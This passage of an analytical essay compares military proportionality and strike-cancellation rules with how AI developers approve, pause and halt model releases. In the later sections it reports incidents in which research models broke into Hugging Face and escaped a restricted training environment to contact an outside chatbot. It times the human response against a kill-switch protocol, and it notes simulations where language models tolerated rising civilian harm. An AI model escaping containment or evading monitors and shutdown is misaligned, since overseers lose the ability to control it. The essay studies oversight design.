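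An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare disasters. A hundred expected deaths a year could mean about 100 deaths every year, or a 1% chance each year of 10,000. Many people would want someone more senior to approve the second, so who must approve should depend on the worst credible outcome as well as the average. Loss of control is even harder to put into the formula, because there may be no past attempts to count.

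A precise figure would therefore be misleading, but a published range with its assumptions could still be useful. A developer could sort releases into broad bands of estimated harm, each perhaps a factor of 100 wide, using the upper end of each release's range. If uncertainty put a release in a higher band, the developer would have a reason to collect better evidence.

Higher bands of estimated harm could then require a more senior approver. A product head might approve a routine update, while the chief executive would decide on a release with a modest chance of serious harm, and the board or an outside body would decide on anything worse. Practice would change most for the riskiest models. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but under a cut-off the chief executive would need the board's agreement before launching these models. The board would also need its own technical staff, because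 otherwise it would be relying on the chief executive's staff for the estimate of harm.

Whoever sets the cut-off should not be the person it restrains. American commanders could set their own cut-off only when the president and defence secretary had not set one. A developer has no equivalent superior. Until a government or a shared body takes on that role, the board is the obvious choice, though its members also have an interest in the company's success.

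### When a cut-off becomes permission

Casualty limits became common partly because officers wanted fewer arguments with lawyers. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, a drone crew believed it had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, says that a military lawyer in Florida blocked the shot because four people nearby might be civilians. Omar escaped. At a conference some months later, American commanders looked for a casualty limit they could agree on in advance to settle such objections. Gersten told Defense Daily that a general with a limit of six could then simply go ahead if there were four people near the target.

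People who use the number this way treat it as settling a legal question that it can't settle. If four bystander deaths are within the limit, nobody has to ask whether the target is worth four lives, or whether waiting ten minutes would spare them. Garlasco's remark that 29 deaths were "not a problem" suggests the same habit.

Approval above the limit can also become routine. Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a higher limit, and says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The journalist Andrew Cockburn, cited by Business Insider, reports that officials almost always approved strikes on important targets that might kill 30 or more civilians. Such a record gives little sign that the review stopped anything, but it doesn't prove that the review was useless, because officers may have asked only when they had a strong case.

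Limiting the harm from each decision also does not limit the total. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, used the casualty value to measure how much civilian harm language models accept when they play national leaders in simulated crises. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Both averages are below the 2003 limit of 30, so someone checking only whether they exceeded it would have seen no problem, even though tolerance had risen by about two-thirds.

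A developer that releases a new version every few weeks could likewise stay under its cut-off each time while the combined risk grew. It could guard against this by applying the cut-off to all its deployed models together. It should also require a written reason for accepting harm below the cut-off, including why no safer release would do, so that a low estimate alone is not enough for approval. If its senior approvers have never refused or changed a release, the board should check whether they had good reason to approve each one.

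## Weighing expected harm against concrete advantage

The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh expected casualties against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" from the attack. Nearly every word of the rule restricts what the commander may count, and lawyers disagree about what most of those words mean.

When delegates negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, Romania, Poland and several other states opposed the proportionality rule, some because they thought it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Other delegations replied that soldiers and civilians are often too close together for an army to avoid all harm, and that a realistic limit was better than none. According to Sari's *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, the delegates accepted the rule once they had tied it to the precautions in Article 57.

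### Expected and incidental harm

A commander must count all civilian harm that is likely, judging by the information reasonably available at the time. This standard works for most air strikes but poorly for small chances of enormous harm.

There is a recent dispute about whether civilian harm must be the lesser effect of an attack to count as "incidental". The legal scholar Luigi Daniele argued in 2024 that it must. Suppose an enemy unit is using the basement of a block of flats. If a bomb would hit at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military targets, Daniele would call the attack indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, however important the unit was.

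Sari objects that this would outlaw almost any fighting in a town. A grenade fired at an armoured vehicle might also shatter a streetlight, and the attack would be illegal because it would damage one civilian object for one military target. The Protocol's drafters mostly used "incidental" to mean "accidental", and Sari concludes that it describes harm the attacker does not want, whatever its size. On this reading, deaths in the flats are incidental even if the attacker is certain they will happen, but the attack is lawful only if they are not excessive.

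Sari's reading fits the treaty better, and national military manuals consistently treat "incidental harm" and "collateral damage" as the same thing. But even on that reading, the word "excessive" still implies a comparison. Daniele's underlying worry is also reasonable, since the ICRC warned in 2024 that under some interpretations military advantage is defined more and more generously while long-term harm to civilians is left out.

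On Sari's reading, misuse of a model would count as incidental harm as long as the developer does not want it, even if some misuse is certain. But a company that sold a model for breaking into strangers' phones could not use the rule to justify the damage, because the damage would be the product's purpose.

### How far knock-on harm counts

The treaty applies the word "direct" to the advantage but not to the harm. Its drafters also declined to limit incidental harm to the immediate vicinity of the target. Lawyers increasingly agree that an attacker must count knock-on effects if they are reasonably foreseeable, such as deaths in a hospital that has lost its electricity. They have not settled how indirect an effect can be and still count.

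Unexploded munitions are one of the clearer cases. A shell that fails to explode may kill a farmer long after the battle, without affecting any soldier. At a 2006 conference on conventional weapons, 76 states noted that the foreseeable effects of unexploded munitions on civilians are a factor in applying the proportionality rule.

Lawyers also disagree about which kinds of harm count. In 2016, the ICRC and Université Laval convened about 20 experts in Quebec to discuss the rule, and the agenda included illness, mental harm, economic loss and displacement. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes the meeting and the positions lawyers and states had taken before it.

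A trial chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal took a broad view of harm in its judgment on the Old Bridge in Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in 1993. It found the harm to the city's Muslims disproportionate because they lost a supply route and suffered psychologically. Critics replied that the treaty lists only death, injury and damage to objects, so distress and inconvenience do not count. The tribunal's appeals chamber later overturned the convictions for destroying the bridge.

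A developer could adopt the foreseeability test. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, cancelled operations are a foreseeable result and belong in the estimate of expected harm. Harm from altered versions of an open-weights model belongs there too, since people routinely alter such models. A general loss of trust in online information is harder to include, because nobody could say how much of it came from one release.

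### What counts as an advantage

The ICRC's Commentary limits "military" advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A manual on air and missile warfare would include anything that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's, but it still excludes purely political, psychological, economic or moral gains. According to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, forcing the enemy to negotiate does not count either.

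The advantage must also be "concrete and direct". The Commentary explains that it should be "substantial and relatively close", and that an attacker should disregard advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. Britain's military manual requires an identifiable and quantifiable advantage that flows directly from the attack, and rules out "some pious hope" of a better military situation one day.

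The law weighs the "anticipated" advantage, which is a forecast, so the attack's chance of success matters. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the prosecution argued that a target's value depends on how likely the attack is to destroy or neutralise it. When the chance is very low, an attacker can hardly claim to anticipate any advantage.

An attack can also harm the attacker's own campaign, since civilian deaths may, for example, make local people less willing to share information about the enemy. Gisel asks how to account for this harm to the campaign but finds no settled answer. Subtracting it from the expected military advantage seems sensible, since ignoring it would overstate what the attack achieves.

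### The attack as a whole

Some attacks achieve little by themselves. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies bombed bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais to make the Germans expect an invasion there. The advantage came mainly from the deception, so judging a single raid by the damage it did would have missed most of its value.

When they joined the Protocol, ten states made declarations to cover such cases: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and Britain. The declarations count the advantage anticipated from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. The ICRC's Commentary considers them redundant because it already regards a coordinated attack in several places as one attack.

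It is harder to decide where the "whole" ends. Neuman argued in 2004 for counting the advantage of the military campaign to which the attack belongs. Others would count only the advantage of an operation with defined limits. If a commander could count the value of winning the war, almost no loss of civilian life would be excessive, and the words "concrete and direct" would have no effect. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) argues that the rule applies to single attacks. It criticises Israeli experts who weighed civilian harm against "the survival of the state", a comparison for which it finds no legal basis.

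An attacker who counts the military advantage from a whole operation should also count the civilian harm from the whole operation. The legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard argues that attackers should estimate both at every level, from the single strike to the overall strategy. Otherwise a commander could compare the gains of a month-long operation with the deaths from one afternoon.

A staged release raises the same issue. A developer might give a model to ten hospitals mainly to learn whether a wider release would be safe. The benefit to those hospitals may be slight, but the developer could fairly count the value of that knowledge to the wider release, provided it also counts the wider release's harm. It could not count the value of its whole effort to build advanced AI. A workable rule would limit the assessment to the stages, users and purposes that the developer has written down in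 advance.

### When harm is excessive

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor called the test a comparison between "unlike quantities and values". Civilian deaths can at least be counted, but the value of a military advantage depends on the circumstances. Sari compares a tank that is attacking friendly troops with an obsolete one in a warehouse. Destroying either removes one tank, but only destroying the first is likely to save anyone that day.

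Most commentators think the proportionality rule requires a reasonable balance. Many add that harm becomes excessive only when the imbalance is clear or significant, which leaves the attacker some room for error. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. A commander can therefore break the proportionality rule without committing that crime.

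No fixed number of deaths is excessive in every case, and the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* rejects judging a whole campaign by its ratio of civilian to military deaths.

Some cases are still easy to judge. During the siege of Sarajevo, Bosnian Serb forses shelled a crowd of about 200 people at a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja. The crowd included a significant number of soldiers and many children. In the Galić case, the tribunal's judges found that an attack on this crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. When there is room for hesitation, the ICRC's Commentary advises that the interests of civilians should prevail.

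### How experts judge the same facts

An experiment suggests that we may not learn much about the rest of the cases from the easy ones. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked people who knew the rule, and people who did not, to apply it. The participants were 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 American citizens (Israel Democracy Institute, *Study Reveals*). All of them read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

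The researchers looked at whether people in each group agreed with one another, responded to relevant facts, and resisted bias. Academics and officers responded appropriately to relevant facts and understood the rule in the abstract, while members of the public did less well. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing on how much harm was acceptable. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did, and the level of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans.

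A questionnaire with two scenarios cannot show how often armies reach inconsistent decisions in practice. A real commander usually has a legal adviser, a staff and some earlier decisions to compare. These may make one army's decisions consistent without making different armies agree. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that what was missing was a coefficient for converting military value into a permitted number of casualties. The team had hoped that experts would help find this coefficient, but they could not.

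Lawyers and philosophers have responded in different ways. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. A follow-up paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, suggests understanding the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. The earlier *‘Excessive’ ambiguity* (2013) called for states to adopt clearer methods and institutional procedures. Cohen's answer is the most useful to a developer, because outsiders can check a process more easily than someone's character.

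The experiment also suggests relying on experts more to compare two options than to decide whether one option is acceptable. If experts recognise the facts that make an attack better or worse but disagree about where to draw the line, their comparisons should be more reliable. A developer could therefore compare its release options with each other before it asks whether the harm from any of them is excessive.

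### A model in two steps

Suppose a developer has several feasible ways to release a model. For each option *i*, let *Hᵢ* be the expected harm to outsiders and *Aᵢ* the expected advantage.

1. Discard option *i* if another option *j* does less harm and offers a similar advantage: *Hⱼ* < *Hᵢ* and *Aⱼ* ≥ (1 − *s*)*Aᵢ*.
2. Of the options that remain, forbid any whose harm is excessive for its advantage: *Hᵢ* > *kAᵢ*.

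Here *s* is the largest share of the advantage that the developer must be willing to give up for a safer option. If *s* is 0.1, two options are similar when the safer one keeps at least 90% of the other's advantage. The coefficient *k* is how much harm each unit of advantage can justify, which corresponds to the number that Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experts could not supply. The law does not specify *s* either.

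The first step combines the duty to choose the least harmful means with the duty to choose the less dangerous target. The second step is the proportionality rule. The developer can always decline to release the model, which in this simple version causes no harm and brings no advantage, so the second step always leaves the developer a lawful choice.

The table applies the model to four options using invented numbers, with *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.25. One point of harm is as bad as one point of advantage is good.

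| Option | Advantage | Harm | Advantage minus harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200 | 90 | 110 | Forbidden at step 2 |
| Public access, light filters | 100 | 12 | 88 | Discarded at step 1 |
| Public access, strict filters | 94 | 8 | 86 | Permitted |
| Vetted users only | 40 | 1 | 39 | Permitted |

A developer seeking the highest net benefit would publish the weights or, if it could not, choose light filters. The two-step procedure rules out both. Light filters fail the first step because strict filters keep 94% of the advantage and do less harm. Open weights pass the first step because no safer option comes close to their 200 points of advantage, but they fail the second because that advantage can justify only 50 points of harm and they exceed that limit.

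The two methods differ most clearly on the choice between light and strict filters. Strict filters give up six points of advantage to prevent four points of harm. Someone maximising net benefit would therefore choose light filters, but the duty to minimise harm requires strict ones because the lost advantage is small.

The procedure permits two options and leaves the developer to choose between them. The law of armed conflict also leaves commanders free to choose among lawful attacks. A developer could reasonably pick the permitted option with the higher net benefit, which here is public access with strict filters.

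The result for open weights depends heavily on *k*. If *k* were 1, the second step would forbid only options that did more harm than good, and open weights would pass. If *k* were 1.5, to reflect the view that only a clear imbalance is excessive, even a release with 100 points of advantage and 140 of harm would pass, so the permissive reading of the legal rule is less strict here than an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits. A developer has good reason to set *k* below 1, since it would be hard to defend a product that it expected to do more harm than good.

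### Chains of small concessions

The first step can discard too much if a developer applies it carelessly. Suppose the developer could make its filters stricter in stages, so that the advantage falls from 100 to 92, 85 and then 78 points, while the harm falls from 10 to 8, 6 and 4. Each stricter version offers a similar advantage to the one before it and does less harm, so the developer eliminates the earlier version. Only the strictest version remains, and the developer has lost 22% of the advantage under a rule that was supposed to allow a loss of at most 10%.

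The developer can prevent this by starting with the least harmful option and working upwards, discarding an option only if one it has already kept offers a similar advantage. It would keep the 78-point version, discard the 85, keep the 92 and discard the 100. Every discarded version then has a safer replacement with at least 90% of its advantage. This method gives the same result as before for the four options in the table.

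The true figures are also unknown. If the harm from public access with strict filters could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, and the limit for that option is 23.5, it passes at the low end of the range but fails at the high end. The Commentary's advice to favour civilians when in doubt would support using the high end. The developer would then have to restrict the model to vetted users until it had better evidence, provided the upper estimate of harm from that option was below 10.

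Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that military decision-support software may reduce proportionality to numerical computation and push aside legal and ethical judgement. The same could happen at a company that relied on the formula alone to approve releases. But the formula can also make disagreements easier to locate. Someone who would publish the weights in the example has to argue that the harm is lower, that the advantage is greater, or that *k* should be higher, rather than just say that the benefits outweigh the risks.

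### Which benefits a developer may count

The model takes the advantage as given, but a developer can change the result by choosing what to count. Suppose 120 of the 200 points for open weights rest on the hope that outside researchers will use them to make important discoveries. If the developer leaves those points out, and the other options' scores include none like them, the advantage of open weights falls to 80. Public access with strict filters then offers more advantage for less harm, so the first step eliminates open weights whatever the value of *k*.

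Developers often cite distant benefits. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He also proposed that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. Even if both ideas are right, neither shows what would change if Anthropic released a particular model this month instead of next.

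Repairing software flaws through Project Glasswing is much closer to a concrete and direct advantage. Anthropic could name the partners, count the patches and compare the result with what older models found. Time saved by programmers can also count if the developer measures it, as can better diagnoses in a hospital that has tested the model on its own cases. The developer should count only the improvement over existing tools, just as marginal risk includes only the danger a model adds.

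A medical benefit can be remote or close, depending on the form it takes. "This model will help cure cancer" is remote, because it gives no date, no users and no result that would prove it wrong. "Twelve laboratories will use this model to choose which compounds to test, and a pilot cut the time by a third" is closer, because someone can check it. That benefit is still uncertain, so the developer should multiply its value by the chance of success, as the Gotovina prosecutors did for military targets.

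National advantage mostly fails the test because, like the survival of the state or the value of winning the war, it is too general. Repairing the networks of a named defence agency could count, since it has identifiable users and a measurable result, but "staying ahead of China" could not. OpenAI's argument that competition helps prevent the concentration of power may be a good one about how to organise the industry, but it has the same problem when used to justify one release, since it would apply equally to almost any product OpenAI chose to launch.

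As in the choice between release options, the calculation excludes revenue. It already includes the benefits to customers, so adding what they pay would count much of the same value twice. Sales could still be evidence of those benefits, since businesses that keep paying for a model after a trial period probably find it useful.

A time limit would make these rules easier to apply. A developer might count only benefits it expects within a year, for users it can identify beforehand. One year is arbitrary, and some real benefits would take longer. But the developer could compare its forecast with the outcome before its next major release, and people would soon notice if the forecasts were always too optimistic.

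### How safety frameworks treat benefits

Safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, mostly set a ceiling on risk instead of weighing risk against benefit. A ceiling has one clear advantage over the proportionality rule, because under a ceiling a developer cannot justify more risk by promising future cures.

But a ceiling allows any harm below it, even for a trivial purpose. If the limit in the worked example were 15 points, it would exclude open weights but allow light filters, even though strict filters are safer and nearly as useful. It would also allow a novelty app with 14 points of harm and two of advantage, which the proportionality rule would reject at any plausible value of *k*. A developer could use both tests, requiring a model to stay below the ceiling and to be useful enough to justify its remaining risk.

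The ceilings are vague. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and scored each below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Someone who thinks a model will do a great deal of good may find its risks more acceptable, so benefits can influence the decision without being recorded.

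The EU's Code of Practice also compares risk with acceptance criteria. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers have to add a safety margin for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may fail to draw out everything the model can do.
- Users may get round the safeguards or disable them.

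Companies must also explain in a report on the model why they are proceeding. They could cite benefits in that explanation, but the comparison itself is between a risk and a criterion. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own frameworks often lack the safety margin. In the two-step model, such a margin would have much the same effect as using the upper estimate of harm.

General standards for managing risk differ on whether the analysis should include good outcomes. ISO 31000, written for all organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide for frontier AI, because protecting people is the main aim.

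An approach that considers only harm can still recognise some benefits. Under an established risk management principle called "globally at least equivalent", an organisation may accept a new risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A developer could use this principle to weigh the software flaws that a model helps repair against the attacks that it makes easier. Both concern harm from cyberattacks, so the comparison is fairly direct. Weighing those repairs against an increased risk of biological attack would be much harder to defend, since the people protected might not be the people endangered, and the worst outcomes are different.

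### Whether distant benefits should count

Excluding distant benefits can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a future treatment would save 10,000 people a year, and releasing a model now has a 5% chance of bringing it forward by a month. The expected gain is about 42 lives (10,000 ÷ 12 × 0.05). Those people are just as real even though nobody can identify them yet, and a developer that ignored them would be treating delay as harmless.

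Many benefits of general-purpose technologies are also unplanned. A rule requiring a developer to name users and results in advance would favour narrow products with predictable customers. It would undervalue open weights in particular, because their main attraction is that anyone can experiment with them.

Developers' safety frameworks cover dangers that may be years away and have no historical record, such as loss of control over AI systems. If a developer counts these speculative disasters but not speculative cures, its calculations will lean towards caution whatever the facts are, and supporters of faster deployment can reasonably object.

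The estimate of 42 lives depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance, however. A 50% chance would raise it to 417, and a 0.05% chance would lower it to less than one. The developer chooses this probability, benefits from a high one and may not learn for decades whether it was right. Britain's manual excludes pious hopes for much the same reason, since a commander could use them to justify almost any attack. Estimates of distant harm are no more reliable, but a developer has less reason to exaggerate them because a high estimate delays its own product.

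A distant benefit can also often be achieved without the most dangerous option. If biologists are the people likely to find the treatment, giving them the model under a restricted release may still save most of the expected 42 lives. The benefit then provides little reason to publish the weights. A developer that wants to count future cures should have to show which researchers would lose access under the safer option and why it could not include them.

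The argument from consistency is harder to answer. A developer that excludes vague benefits should also exclude equally vague harms, such as a loss of trust that nobody can trace to one release. The developer should count a distant harm or benefit if it can describe how it would come about and has some evidence for the steps. A cure could then count without meeting the one-year limit, but only if the developer had evidence for each step from the release to the patient.

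International law has one body of rules on whether a state may go to war and another on how it may fight. A commander cannot excuse excessive civilian deaths by arguing that the cause is just. By analogy, the general hope that advanced AI will make the world richer, healthier or safer would belong in a public decision about whether and how fast to develop it, and each developer would have to justify a particular release by what that release is likely to do.

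Developers could reply that governments have mostly not decided how fast AI should advance, so in practice society sets the pace through company releases. But a company that counted the general promise of AI in favour of its own release would then be privately making a decision for the public about a product it sells. If it thinks the long-term benefits of a release justify an otherwise excessive risk, it could make that case to a government or another outside body with the power to refuse.

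## Cancelling or suspending when circumstances change

A commander may lawfully approve a strike on an isolated warehouse, and a bus full of evacuees may then stop beside it while the aircraft is on its way. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would now be excessive. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military target or has special protection.

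### How long the duty lasts

Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack, whereas other duties are addressed to planners and decision-makers. The ICRC's Commentary concludes that it applies above all to the people carrying out the attack, who are often the last to see the target. A pilot who finds a red cross painted on the roof cannot rely on headquarters' approval to bomb the building. Pilots are less able to judge whether harm would be excessive, because headquarters may know much more about why the target matters, so the sensible course is usually to suspend the attack and ask headquarters.

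The words "becomes apparent" make more sense when read together with the duties of constant care and verification, as a requirement to keep watching as far as is feasible. Read alone, they could suggest that attackers need to act only on changes they happen to notice, which would reward them for not looking. In a cyber example from the Tallinn Manual, an attacker has hidden malicious code in an enemy's military network and is about to activate it when its staff discover that the enemy has just connected its emergency services to the same network. The attacker must suspend the operation until it has reassessed the harm to civilians.

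Watching for changed circumstances takes people and time. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such a pace can overwhelm an army's capacity to check what surrounds each target.

The duty ends when nobody can intervene. Gunners cannot call back a shell, but they can stop firing the rest of the barrage. The ICRC's study of customary law makes this limit explicit by requiring each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. The duty lasts longer with guided weapons. Some crews choose a patch of empty ground before they fire, so they can steer the missile there if a civilian walks into view.

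### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO described the bridge as part of a supply route for Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. The first missile hit a passenger train that was crossing the bridge. The crew then fired a second missile at the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, told reporters that the man guiding the first missile was concentrating on his aim point and saw the train less than a second before impact. The crew still believed they had to destroy the bridge, so they circled back and aimed at the other end. Clark said that smoke and cloud then covered the bridge, and that the train had slid forward after the first impact.

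Clark showed a video from the weapon to support this account, but NATO later admitted that the footage had run at about three times its true speed. The committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor thought the crew had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to notice the train and react, even on a critic's longer estimate of the time available.

The committee considered the bridge a legitimate target and found no basis for investigating the first missile. It was divided over whether the crew had been reckless in firing the second, but agreed that the incident did not meet its criteria for an investigation, and the prosecutor did not open one.

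Amnesty International objected that the crew knew by the second launch that a train was on the bridge, and so had to stop unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the expected deaths. NATO had never claimed that it was. The crew may honestly have thought the far end was clear, but the committee estimated that the whole bridge was about 50 metres long, and the bridge would still have been there an hour later. Amnesty's argument about the second missile seems right, at least on the public facts.

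The first missile is a different problem because seven seconds was too short to consult anyone, so the passengers' safety depended on what NATO had done before the launch. Amnesty faulted NATO for not making sure that no civilian traffic was near the bridge.

### A signal, a person and a switch

A developer that adopts this duty needs a signal that something has gone wrong, a person with the authority to act on it, and a working off switch. At Grdelica, the signal came too late to stop the first missile, but the crew had both the signal and the ability to hold fire before launching the second.

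OpenAI wrote a rule for the first two parts in August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

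OpenAI's rule is stricter than the treaty's. Its staff must stop unless they can rule out the reason for stopping, whereas the treaty requires a stop only once that reason has become apparent. The stricter rule makes sense because developers can usually restart a training run from a saved copy, so a false alarm wastes time and money but does little other harm. It also gives the decision to staff on call, who may see the problem hours before the chief executive does. But the research team may want its run to continue, so each team should be able to order a pause on its own.

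The arrangement failed a month later, on 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The table combines the August rule with timings from OpenAI's incident report, as cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

| Minutes after first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 | The monitoring system raises an alert |
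| About 15 | A member of staff acknowledges it |
| About 42 | The 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm would end |
| About 160 | Staff stop the run by hand |

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. The monitoring was quick and someone was available, so this was the obvious failure. But staff could also stop the run by hand, and they took about two hours longer to do so than the August rule would have allowed if it covered this alert. A developer should therefore not assume that an automatic stop has worked until someone has checked that the model is no longer running.

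OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to validate its fixes and finish further adversarial testing before resuming. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with alignment improvements. In the treaty's terms, it suspended most of the work and cancelled that model's original training run.

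The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, when it said that it had tightened security and barred internet access. For three weeks, outsiders did not know that training had restarted or whether OpenAI had met its own conditions.

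In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new central switch connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The switch halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the switch itself goes down. The second feature matters more than the speed, because a broken switch then stops the model instead of leaving it running.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and then allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took their full time, the halt itself would account for about 1% of the delay. In September, if someone had decided to stop as soon as the alert was acknowledged, and had used a switch this fast, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes instead of 160.

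A company with a faster switch is also held to a higher standard, just as an army with better technology is. OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to excuse another delay of two and a half hours.

### Stopping part of the work

A stop can be partial. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed each type of work separately. By 18 August some work had resumed, but a significant number of jobs still had to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research first.

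That order is well justified because researchers may need to run a model to find out why it misbehaved, whereas an air force can call off a raid and still investigate.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Besides the breach, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is easier to defend for a suspension than for a cancellation.

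Stopping a model after release can hurt the people who depend on it, whereas calling off an attack usually makes civilians near the target safer. A clinic that uses a model to sort urgent referrals, for example, may be worse off if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. A developer could reduce this harm by moving users to an older model, as Anthropic does when its classifiers block a request to Fable 5. The developer would need to keep the older model running and tell important customers in advance how the switch would work.

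### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, but reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

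Lotz is right. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. The essay also describes two other decisions, which probably caused the confusion. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing.

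These decisions correspond to different military duties. Amodei writes that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the pretraining delay. The delay is therefore more like a commander's decision to postpone an operation until better equipment arrives than a decision to abort a strike. The pause on releases is closer to the duty in Article 57(2)(b), because Anthropic had learned that a precaution it was relying on fell short. Anthropic also limited staff use, which was a partial suspension.

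Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false public statement would risk exposure by a whistleblower. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, which at least sets a date for reviewing the decision.

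Alongside his proposals for legislation, Amodei announced an experiment that would give Anthropic more time to notice a problem. Lotz reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait will be useful only if staff spend it testing the model and can extend the wait if they find a problem.

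### A stop imposed by the state

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two deployed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was directed at foreign access but forced Anthropic to shut the models down.

Accounts differ on why the government imposed the controls. Chow reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic points to the Amazon researchers' demonstration, which it says weaker models could also produce. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the government never explained the controls. These accounts may be compatible if Anthropic learned of the concern without a formal explanation.

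The order took Fable 5 away from the public within days, even though the government had no access to the model's code and the company objected, disputing the danger. The grounds for the order are much harder to defend. If weaker models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little misuse, and its users lost it for almost three weeks.

The order also had no published test for when it would end. A state that takes this power should have to name the danger, say what would remove it and review the order by a fixed date. It could keep technical details secret where they would help attackers. Shoker and Dorsey note that using export controls in this way is hard to reconcile with the government's own executive order, which emphasised voluntary compliance.

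American politicians have since disagreed about who should decide when to shut a system down. Stan describes a House bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave the decision with companies. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order directing state officials to work towards a kill switch for frontier AI and to test it regularly. The regular tests may be the most useful part, given what happened at OpenAI two days later.

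Some experts doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world, which are designed so that one failure does not interrupt the service, and the developer may not control all of them. But a developer that hosts its own model can at least find out where it is running.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

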